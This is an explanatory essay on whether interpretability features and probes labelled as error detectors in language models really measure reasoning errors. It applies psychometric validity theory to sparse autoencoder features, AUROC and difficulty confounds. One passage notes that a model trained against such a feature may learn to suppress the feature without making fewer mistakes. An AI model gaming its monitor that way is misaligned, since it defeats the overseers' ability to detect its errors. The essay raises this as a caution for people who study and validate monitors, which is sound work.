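# Construct validity of interpretability features said to detect reasoning errors

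## What it means for a model feature to detect a reasoning error

Language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, some of which are wrong. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers a model computes internally, have found patterns in those numbers that respond to faulty reasoning, and they often call these patterns error detectors. If the name is right, such a pattern could catch mistakes that a reader of the output would miss. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the property, or construct, it is supposed to measure. For an error detector, the construct is a specified kind of reasoning error.

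Suppose a model writes "327 + 471 = 788". The true sum is 798. Inside the model, a feature with the label "arithmetic error" takes a high value as the last digits appear. The obvious reading is that the feature responds to the mistake. But the mistake is one of several things present at that moment, and any of them could be the cause:

- The sum is false.
- The sum is hard, at least by the model's standards. (This one needs no carrying, so difficulty is a weaker suspect than it would be for 687 + 575, though a feature that responds to all three-digit addition would fire on both.)
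- 788 is an unusual string of digits, or one that rarely follows an equals sign in the training text.
- The model was close to undecided about which digit to write.
- The line stands late in a long piece of working, where errors tend to collect anyway.

Every item listed after the false sum is a correlate, a property that tends to occur with errors and could alone explain the feature's response.

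These rival explanations are plausible. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models check the arithmetic in short word problems. The models could often reject a solution that gave 5 + 8 = 16 in the working and then 13 apples in the answer. When the wrong number appeared in both places, they usually accepted the solution. One model got only about 12% of such test pairs right, although all four could compute 5 + 8 without error. The check depended on components that compare the digits in two places, so "mismatched numbers" would be an accurate label for a feature built on them. Such a feature would have nothing to compare in "327 + 471 = 788", where the wrong total appears only once.

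### Activations, features and probes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the activation. The activation is often written $h_i^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $i$ is the position.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit. Anyone with access to the model's internals can compute its value for any input. For a direction $w$, the value is the dot product $w \cdot h_i^\ell$, which is large when the activation points strongly the same way as $w$. It is an assumption that concepts correspond to directions, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call it the linear representation hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations while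 the model runs, to see how the output changes.

A feature's label is separate from the feature itself. It is a short description that people, or another model, attach after looking at what makes the feature fire. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats any such description as a hypothesis to test on new examples that include near misses.

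To build a probe, researchers first choose a property, then collect activations with and without it and train a small classifier to tell them apart. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes to predict, from the activation at the equals sign, whether the model will get a sum such as 327 + 471 right. A probe can learn only the distinction in its labels, and these labels covered only the first digit of the answer, so 788 would have counted as correct even though the sum is 798.

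The equals sign also comes before the answer, so these probes predict an error the model has not yet written. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took activations even earlier, after the model had read a question but before it had produced any tokens, and a linear probe could still predict whether the answer would be correct. In models that sometimes answered "I don't know", that reply correlated closely with the probe's score, which suggests that the same direction also encodes the model's confidence. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also used activations from before the answer, with separate probes for the model's expected success rate and for how hard humans find the problem. These are reasonable things to measure, but they are different from an actual arithmetic error.

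### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single units in a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them awkward to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few features out of many thousands or millions. Its encoder turns the activation into feature values $f(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get the activation back. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

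$$\big\| x - \left(W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}\right) \big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by pairing small values with long directions. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could contain a good deal of information that no feature expresses.

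That formula has no term for errors or meaning. An SAE feature becomes an "arithmetic error" feature only when someone looks at its top examples and gives it that label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the sparsity penalty favours simple, stable cues over the more varied reasoning they accompany. In its tests, between 45% and 90% of candidate "reasoning" features fired when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Screening only partly solves this problem. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes an audit of SAE features that predict wrong answers, in which 26 of the 55 features that passed an artifact filter were still tagged as artifacts or semantic content.

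Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders, which are sparse networks like SAEs. An SAE learns to reconstruct the activation it receives, but a transcoder learns to produce the output of an MLP sublayer, which transforms the activation at one token position at a time. An SAE feature therefore describes something present at a point in the model, while a transcoder feature describes part of what the sublayer does with its input. Most transcoders imitate one layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also describes cross-layer transcoders, which learn to predict contributions to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

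Most people who want to examine an error feature do not need to train their own SAEs or transcoders. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides open ones for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the series of steps a model writes before its answer in one attempt at a problem. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model writes 5 + 9 = 14, then 7 × 14 = 98, then 98 + 7 = 105, but the right answer is 147. Every equation in the trace is true, but the second step is an error because the model multiplied before finishing the brackets. If a feature labelled as detecting false equations activated on this trace, that would be evidence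 against the label, even though the trace contains a reasoning error.

In longer traces, there is also the problem of identifying what went wrong and where. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took incorrect traces from two Qwen3 models, cut them off at successive steps, and had the model finish each fragment several times. On some problems, the model almost never succeeded even when it started from scratch. In other traces, a correct answer remained reachable until the end, but the model missed it. In the rest, the answer was reachable up to a certain step and practically unreachable after it.

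That last group is the closest to what most people would call a reasoning error, and a standard probe, trained on whether final answers were right or wrong, did badly on it. On the larger model, the probe gave 81% of the traces lost at a single step at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of those where the right answer had remained reachable. Locating the step where the trace was lost was even harder. These steps mostly come late, and no single probe located them better than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

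### AUROC and Cohen's d

Two statistics turn up in nearly every claim about an error detector. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case (here, an error) a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

Suppose a detector scores two false sums at 0.9 and 0.4, and three true sums at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each false sum with each true sum gives six pairs. The false sum has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers report the AUROC multiplied by 100.

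AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so it can make a detector look more usable than it is. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on patterns of transcoder activity. On a task with Boolean expressions, it reached an AUROC of 0.76, well ahead of every alternative they tried. Only 0.2% of the steps in that task were wrong. At the threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flagged 79% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 19 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms.

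Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a feature averages 3.0 on false sums and 2.0 on true ones, and the standard deviation is 2.0 in both groups, d is 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Cohen himself regarded these cut-offs as arbitrary, according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*. They are lenient for judging a detector. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, and a d of 0.8 to about 0.71, which means that the feature would score the true sum higher than the false one in nearly three out of ten random pairs.

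AUROC and d are computed only from scores and labels. A feature that tracks a correlate of error will therefore score well on both as long as the correlate and the error occur together in the test data.

### When a detector follows difficulty

Problem difficulty is probably the correlate of error that most threatens validity. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 hard problems wrong and 5 of 100 easy ones. A detector that ignores the working and outputs 1 for every hard problem and 0 for every easy one has an AUROC of 0.81, even though it flags 40 correct solutions and misses all five wrong solutions to the easy problems.

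If reviewers used this detector to choose which answers to check, they would check the hard problems, which they might well have picked without help, and miss the mistakes that nobody expects. If the detector instead triggered automatic retries, many of the retries would redo correct answers.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored 192,000 attempts by the model DeepSeek-R1 using only an estimate of each problem's difficulty, with no access to the attempt being scored, and obtained an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes that read a model's activations early in an attempt report similar values, between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut also rebuilt one of those probes as closely as possible. It reached 0.849 after only four tokens when attempts at many problems were pooled, but 0.496 when attempts at the same problem were compared, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from distinguishing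 between problems.

Activations can carry information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), leaving difficulty out of the baseline made the activations' contribution look about three times as large as it was, but on a logic task they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A program that read only the visible text did about as well, so much of that signal was also in the text. A repeat on a second version of the model was inconclusive, with the probe scoring the correct answer higher in 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%).

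## What construct validity requires

A feature that tracks problem difficulty can still predict errors, which may be enough for someone who only wants predictions. But calling it an arithmetic-error detector is also a claim about what it measures. Psychologists have debated how to support such claims since the 1950s, and they broadly agree on which evidence to collect but disagree about what it proves.

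### Constructs and networks

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard. An employer can compare scores on a block-moving test with later job performance, without being interested in block-moving itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no such standard, such as tests of anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is meant to predict sweating, researchers need to report only that correlation and a description of the study. If it is meant to measure proneness to anxiety, they must also consider that it may pick out ambitious students, who would be upset by failing too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore added more invented results. The test correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and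 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, but it has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with both of these, so the ambition explanation is now hard to defend.

This reasoning works only because some theory connects anxiety with other things. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, which is a set of laws, many of them statistical, that link constructs to each other and to things people can observe. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the links must lead to observations.

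A researcher therefore has to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. In the problem 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model wrote 7 × 14 = 98 before adding the last 7. The equation is true but the step is wrong, so a feature for false equations should have stayed low and a feature for wrong steps should have fired. High activation here would support the claim that a feature detects wrong steps and count against the claim that it detects false equations. More data will not settle a disagreement between researchers until they say which error they mean.

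Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but they thought data could set bounds on it. If a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which therefore lies between 36% and 84%. The same calculation would work for a feature that correlates 0.40 with difficulty and 0.60 with the falsity of the equation, but only on a test set where the false equations are no harder than the true ones. Otherwise difficulty and error are correlated, and some of the variance attributed to difficulty belongs to the construct.

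### Correlations that are too high

A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, took as their classic case a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. In the data they reprinted, three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.36 with three subtests of mental alertness. If social intelligence were a separate ability, its subtests should have correlated more strongly with each other than with tests of something else.

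Campbell and Fiske concluded that a new measure needs both convergent and discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure does not follow constructs it should be distinct from. An arithmetic-error feature that correlates with difficulty as strongly as with errors lacks discriminant evidence, as the social intelligence test did.

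Campbell and Fiske pointed out that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. To separate the two systematically, they measured several traits by several methods and put the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For a feature, the method includes the way researchers made the examples. If they produced every false equation by changing one digit of a true one, the feature may respond to whatever those edits have in common. Agreement between two probes is weak evidence if both learned from the same labels at neighbouring layers. Campbell and Fiske called agreement between very similar methods reliability and reserved validity for agreement between very different ones, though they saw the two as ends of a continuum. Better evidence would come from false equations that the model wrote unprompted, labelled using a calculator.

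### Six predictions for an arithmetic-error feature

We can use these ideas to write a small network for one feature. In this example, the construct is a written equation whose stated result is false, and the feature's score is its highest value on any token of that result.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| False equations score higher than true ones when both sets contain the same operands and the same totals. | The average difference is close to zero. |
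| False results also raise the score in other formats, such as words, tables and subtractions. | The score rises only for equations written as a + b = c. |
| True results in an unexpected form, such as words in a column of digits, leave the score low. | They raise it about as much as false results do. |
| Among true equations, the score hardly changes as the sums get harder for the model. | Hard true sums score as high as easy false ones. |
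| A true equation that is the wrong step, such as 7 × 14 = 98 in the bracket problem, leaves the score low. | It scores like a false equation. |
| False equations that the model wrote by itself raise the score. | Only errors that researchers planted raise it. |

The balanced comparison of operands and totals needs sets of four equations. 327 + 471 is 798 and 317 + 471 is 788, so swapping the totals makes two true equations into two false ones. If $f$ is the feature's score, the quantity of interest is

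$$\Delta = \frac{f(327+471=788) + f(317+471=798)}{2} - \frac{f(327+471=798) + f(317+471=788)}{2}$$

Each pair of operands and each total appears once on each side of the minus sign. Suppose the feature scores 3 on equations containing the digits 788 and 0 on the others. Both averages are then 1.5, so $\Delta$ is zero, as it should be. A feature that scores 2 on false equations and 0 on true ones gives a $\Delta$ of 2. One set of four equations shows very little, so a real test would average over hundreds of sets.

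A feature with a positive $\Delta$ may be detecting surprise rather than error. A model that can add expects 798 after 327 + 471 and 788 after 317 + 471, so a feature that fires on any unexpected token would also have a positive $\Delta$. True results in an unexpected form are included to test for this, because they are surprising but correct. The model's own mistakes are the opposite case, because the model often writes a wrong digit after giving it a high probability. A feature that responds to planted errors but misses the model's own is probably tracking the gap between what the model expected and what it read. This is the most damaging result in the table for anyone who hoped to catch the model's mistakes.

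The closeness of the comparison cases also matters. A feature for false sums that stays low on "Paris is the capital of Italy" has passed an easy test. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* (2026), an online specification for claims about circuits (groups of model components said to carry out a task), likewise distinguishes informative comparison tasks, which are related to the original task, from trivial ones. It also requires researchers to name a metric, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence. Here that might mean an average $\Delta$ of at least one standard deviation of the feature's score, on 500 sets of equations not used to find the feature. According to the specification, no published circuit paper is known to state such a condition in advance.

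Suppose a prediction fails because the feature fires on the true equation 7 × 14 = 98 in the bracket problem. Cronbach and Meehl allowed three explanations for such a failure. The feature may not measure false equations. The theory that produced the prediction may be wrong, perhaps because the model does not separate false equations from wrong steps, in which case the construct needs a new definition. Or the experiment may be at fault, for instance if a false equation earlier in the prompt was still affecting the activations. Cronbach and Meehl permitted changing the label, for example to "calculation error", only with new data, because the new label was made to fit the old results.

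### Validity for a purpose

These requirements do not specify how much evidence is enough. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature gave much more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence a particular case needs. Kane proposed choosing evidence to fit the details of the interpretation. The researcher writes out the argument from the raw score to the conclusion or decision, then looks for evidence on each assumption in it, especially the doubtful ones.

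This approach is part of a broader change in how psychologists used the word "validity." Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, treated validity as a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick also included the values behind a score's interpretation and the social consequences of its use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, cites the American testing profession's official standards as the consensus. These standards likewise define validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation for a proposed use.

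For the arithmetic-error feature, then, the necessary evidence depends on what someone wants to do with it:

- A company wants to pick 100 worked answers out of 10,000 for a person to check. It needs to know that high scores go with false sums in its own traffic, and that the ranking beats what a reviewer could do from the questions alone. If the feature turns out to follow surprise, the company can live with that.
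- A researcher wants to write that the model represents the falsity of its own equations. Here all six predictions matter, and a good ranking on one dataset is weak support.
- A developer wants to train the model to keep the feature low. Correlations measured before training are poor evidence for this, because the model may learn to lower the feature without making fewer mistakes. The developer needs an independent count of false sums after training.

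Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objected that this way of speaking uses one word for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. The objection has force for features. A detector could respond only to false sums and still be useless to a reviewer who can check them with a calculator. A feature that tracks surprise might save the company a good deal of work even if its label is wrong. It is clearer to judge meaning and usefulness separately and, following Kane, to ask which conclusion the evidence is meant to support.

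### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this definition, everything else, including the network of predictions, is a way of finding out whether the test is valid.

Borsboom's main objection was to treating correlation as sufficient for validity. The dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* points out that height and weight correlate at about 0.80, yet a bathroom scale does not measure height. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are correlated because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but an instrument that measures one does not measure the other.

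Difficulty can raise both the feature's activation and the chance of a wrong answer, even when the falsity of the equation has no effect on the feature. Under Borsboom's definition, such a feature is not even a weak error detector.

Unlike a causal relation, a correlation also depends on the test set. Borsboom gives the example of a set of rods of equal length. A ruler's readings have zero correlation with the true lengths because the lengths don't vary, even though the ruler works well. Likewise, a good error feature would show no correlation with error on a test set that contained only false equations.

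What would causation mean for "327 + 471 = 788"? It is easy to show that changing the last part of the text changes the activations, since almost any edit does. The claim is that the falsity makes the difference, and the balanced sets of four equations test something close to that. (Whether the feature in turn affects what the model writes is a separate question, which the definition leaves open.)

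The definition allows a measure to be valid even when other things also affect it. Borsboom said that differences in intelligence need not be the only cause of differences in IQ scores. By the same reasoning, a feature that responds slightly to false equations and much more strongly to long ones would count as valid, although nobody could use its raw values to find mistakes. Catching such a case requires Campbell and Fiske's discriminant evidence.

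### Where the accounts part

The probe that Bulut rebuilt, for example, did well across many problems but no better than guessing among attempts at the same problem. Cronbach and Meehl would count the second result as a failed prediction and ask whether the probe, the theory or the experiment was at fault. Campbell and Fiske would say that the probe had failed to distinguish error from difficulty. Kane would say that its validity depends on how it is used. Someone might reasonably use it to send hard problems to a stronger model, but should not use it to choose the best of ten attempts at one problem. Borsboom and colleagues would say that, if difficulty explains the first result, the probe is not a valid measure of error for either use.

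Accounts of validity also differ on whether it belongs to a test or to an interpretation of its results. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and Messick and Kane took a similar view. Borsboom replied with the example of a test whose only item is "write down a number between 70 and 130". The interpretation that the answers measure no psychological attribute is very well supported and therefore valid, even though the test plainly is not. A similar problem arises in interpretability research, where a paper may give excellent evidence for a modest reading of a feature ("this direction predicts wrong final answers on this dataset") while its title calls the feature an error detector.

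Borsboom's case against networks is more serious, because many different things can fit the same network. If intelligence is whatever goes up with general knowledge and down with criminal behaviour, then many things are intelligence. Similarly, "whatever is higher on false sums than on true ones" describes surprise as well as error. Each added prediction rules out some candidates, but a short list of predictions will rarely leave only one. Cronbach and Meehl knew that psychology's networks were incomplete, and accepted that its constructs were vague as a result. Borsboom answered that a match between the network and the data is only a sign that the test may be measuring something real, and that validity means the test does measure it.

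Supporters of the network and causal views would run most of the same experiments on an error feature. They would disagree if the results matched the predictions and someone then found a new correlate of the feature. On the network view, the label was provisionally justified and the network now needs another prediction, while on the causal view the label may have been false all along.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

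In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compared the network, argument and causal accounts as foundations for testing abilities such as reasoning in language models, and favored Cronbach and Meehl's network account.

Freiesleben's objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability research could in principle identify this attribute by finding the components that produce the behaviour, but its successes are mostly narrow, such as finding mechanisms for Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. The argument account helps people justify inferences from a score, but gives them little help in saying what the construct is.

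Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. Researchers first draw up a network for the ability. For reasoning, this might include tasks such as continuing a sequence, a positive link with working memory, and no link with emotional intelligence. They then build a benchmark for each task and check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts the outcomes people want to use it for. Next they test whether scores across many models show the expected correlations. Finally, they resolve conflicts between the results and the network by changing either the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben thinks they should often suspect the benchmarks first. One reply to the complaint that psychologists' networks are too thin is that researchers can run dozens of benchmarks on the same model more easily than they can give dozens of tests to the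 same people.

This argument works well for benchmarks of reasoning but less well for arithmetic-error features, because there is little doubt that arithmetic errors exist. Recognizing that 327 + 471 is not 788 requires no theory of mind, and the attribute is as narrow as the ones Freiesleben concedes to interpretability. Researchers can also vary it at will, which benchmark designers cannot do with a model's reasoning ability. The doubt returns if the label describes the model rather than the text, as in "the model notices its mistake". Researchers then have to say what noticing consists of, and studying the network is probably the best way to start.

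The sensible approach for a feature is to define its label with a nomological network and hold that label to the causal standard. Freiesleben allows for this kind of combination, noting that philosophers have proposed treating the accounts as complementary and adding a causal interpretation where possible.

### From tests to features

A psychological test collects answers to many items from many people. A feature gives one number per token in one model, and the text varies. In the closest analogy, each equation takes the place of a person, and the feature is a test with a single item.

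Psychologists often test a scale's internal consistency by checking, for example, whether people who agree with one item on a dominance scale also agree with the others. A single feature is like a one-item test, so it has no other items to compare. The closest substitute is to write the same equation in several ways and check whether the feature gives similar scores.

Repeating a test on a language model is easy but uninformative. Borsboom recalls a lecturer who introduced test theory by pretending to brainwash people between sittings, so that each could take the same test again with no memory of it. A language model can routinely be retested this way, since a fresh run retains nothing from the last one. But the same text produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, so the two runs would agree just as closely for a feature that measured nothing of interest.

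In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warned that a causal claim about differences between people does not carry over to what happens inside any one of them. Language models have a large advantage over people here, because a researcher can change a digit in the input, run the same model again and compare the activations directly, so the evidence comes from within one individual.

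A validation result applies only to the model in which the feature was tested. A psychologist can give the same anxiety test to a new group of people and check whether it still works, but a feature cannot be reused this way because another model has different activations and its own directions. A feature with the same label in that model is a new test that needs its own validation. The old network of predictions and the equations are still useful, but the old scores are not evidence about the new feature.

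Unlike anxiety, arithmetic has correct answers, and a calculator can check every sum. Cronbach and Meehl recommended construct validation for cases where no yardstick is fully adequate. It is still relevant to a feature tested on arithmetic, partly because people with a calculator don't need the feature to find false sums. They want a detector for mistakes that are hard to check, such as a wrong assumption in a long proof, and false sums are a convenient place to learn whether one exists. A claim about those harder mistakes goes beyond what a calculator can check, so it needs support from the rest of the nomological network.

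The labels for those harder mistakes often come from people or from other models, and they may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl described how a measure can become more trusted than the criterion that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. They later trusted thermometers over their own skin because thermometers agreed better with each other and made the laws of physics more regular. An error feature might one day be trusted over a human marker, but it would first need a comparable record of success on other predictions, and disagreement with the marker is not by itself evidence for the feature.

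Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychology researchers use networks to quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Interpretability is no further along, at least by the standard in Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, which gives no published paper its top grade.

Selecting features also carries a larger risk of chance findings than test designers usually face. A psychologist writes items with a construct in mind and keeps the ones that work, whereas an interpretability researcher can search a whole sparse autoencoder for the feature that best separates correct equations from incorrect ones. If an autoencoder had 34 million features, none of them related to errors, and the researcher tested each at the 0.001 level, about 34,000 would pass by chance. The best of these could perform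 well on the equations used to select it, so those equations cannot also count as evidence for its label.

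## How features are labelled today and what evidence supports the labels

Most published labels for SAE features come from some version of a four-step procedure. Researchers shortlist features by comparing two sets of text, then read the passages on which each shortlisted feature fires most strongly. A language model describes what those passages have in common, because people don't have time to read passages for millions of features. Finally, the researchers score the description by how well it can be used to predict where the feature fires on other text. Another language model usually makes these predictions.

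### Choosing and describing a feature

Suppose we have 500 solutions that contain a false sum and 500 that don't. For every feature, we subtract its average value on the second set from its average on the first, and keep the features with the largest differences. This is quick and will probably find a good error feature if the SAE has one, but it will also find features for anything else that is more common in the first set. If the false sums come mostly from harder problems, the shortlist may include features for long numbers and for phrases like "let me check that".

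The passages people read to label a feature are an unusual sample. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with passages from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a feature is not the same as its top examples. Text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature at its median strength is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own ratings. Templeton and colleagues knew that their labels fitted weak activations less well, but argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair answer for steering, but a detector needs a threshold. If the label is only true near the top of the range, a threshold low enough to catch most errors will also catch a lot of text that the label doesn't describe.

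Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, avoided some of this problem by ranking each feature's activations by strength and taking five passages from each quarter, 20 in all. They also had three different language models describe each feature and measured how far the descriptions agreed. Agreement gives a label some support, but Kim and colleagues point out that the models may share biases. For example, all three could call a feature "arithmetic errors" because all three were given hard sums with wrong answers.

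### What the scores measure

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three common scores: simulation, detection and fuzzing. Kim and colleagues add one based on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Templeton and colleagues used a rating scale from 0 to 3. The table applies all five to a feature labelled "arithmetic error".

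| Score | How it works | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A language model reads the description and guesses the feature's value at each token. The score compares the guesses with the real values by correlation. | False sums are rare in ordinary text, so the sample may contain few on which the feature fails to fire. |
| Detection | A language model reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature should fire. | Random prose is easy to reject, so "written sum" might score just as well. |
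| Fuzzing | Researchers put markers around some tokens, and a language model judges whether they marked the ones that activate the feature. | "Digits after an equals sign" would also point to the right tokens. |
| Embedding | A program checks whether the passages that activate the feature lie closer to the description than other passages do. | "327 + 471 = 788" and "327 + 471 = 798" are nearly the same text, so their embeddings are probably close too. |
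| Rating from 0 to 3 | A language model rates how well the description fits the text where the feature fires. | Errors on which the feature stays silent never come up. |

A wrong label can score well on detection. In an invented example, a feature fires on every written sum, true or false, but its 20 sampled passages come from a collection of failed homework, and 18 of them contain a false sum. We mix them with 20 random passages of prose and ask a language model to predict where the feature fires, using the label "arithmetic error". The model picks the 18 passages with false sums and rejects the other 22, two of them wrongly, so it gets 38 of 40 right, or 95%. If we add 20 passages with true sums, the feature should not fire on them according to the label, but it fires on all 20. The score falls to 38 of 60, or 63%.

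A feature is specific if the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues focused on specificity and said sensitivity was harder to measure, partly because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check of sensitivity, they confirmed that the bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Researchers who study arithmetic errors have less reason to leave sensitivity unmeasured, since a short program can generate as many false sums as they need.

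### Why the examples behind a label cannot confirm it

A researcher who writes a label from 20 passages, or changes one after a failed prediction, has fitted it to data already seen, so the label needs testing on new data. Fresh passages from the same source are better evidence, but they have the same accidental correlations. If false sums in that source nearly always appear in hard problems, a feature that responds to hard problems will still pass as a detector of false sums. The test therefore also needs easy problems with false sums and hard problems with true ones.

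The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues grades the evidence for a feature description in much this way:

- It is weak if only selected activating examples support the label.
- It is moderate if the description predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative.
- Stronger evidence comes from hard negatives (cases that resemble the concept but lack it) and counterexamples, and from showing that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

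Lamsiyah and colleagues mention tests for "descriptive collision", where one explanation also fits unrelated features. For example, the label "mistakes in mathematical working" might fit hundreds of features in a large SAE. A good score for one of them would then be weak evidence of what that particular feature responds to.

Scores also depend on how researchers choose the text fragments for the test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random fragments, and then on random fragments alone. Scores on random fragments were significantly lower, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. According to the paper, random samples should understate the true correlation, because these features are rarely very active and a small sample misses most of the strong activations. That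 seems right, but it means two interpretability scores are comparable only if they use the same kind of sample.

### Anthropic's code-error feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested an error label more carefully than most later researchers have. The feature came from the smallest of their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about a million features. They first tested it on a short Python function for adding two numbers, in which the variable `right` was misspelled as `rihgt`. The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

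This activation pattern fits several labels, including "Python bugs" and "typos", so the researchers looked for texts on which the labels would disagree. The feature also activated on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on the same misspelling in English street directions, so it was not a general typo detector. It did activate on bugs without typos, such as a division by zero and a request to repeat a message minus one times. The dataset examples that activated it included code that overflowed an array, added a string to an integer, or asserted that 1 equals 2.

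"Scaling Monosemanticity" concluded that one feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, and this label is much better supported than one based on top examples alone would be. However, the feature also activated on a program exiting with a nonzero error code, which may be exactly what its programmer intended. "Signs of trouble in a program" would cover that case better than "bugs". The published checks also lack an example of code that looks wrong but works, such as a function that names its second parameter `rihgt` and uses that spelling consistently. A bug feature should activate only weakly on such code.

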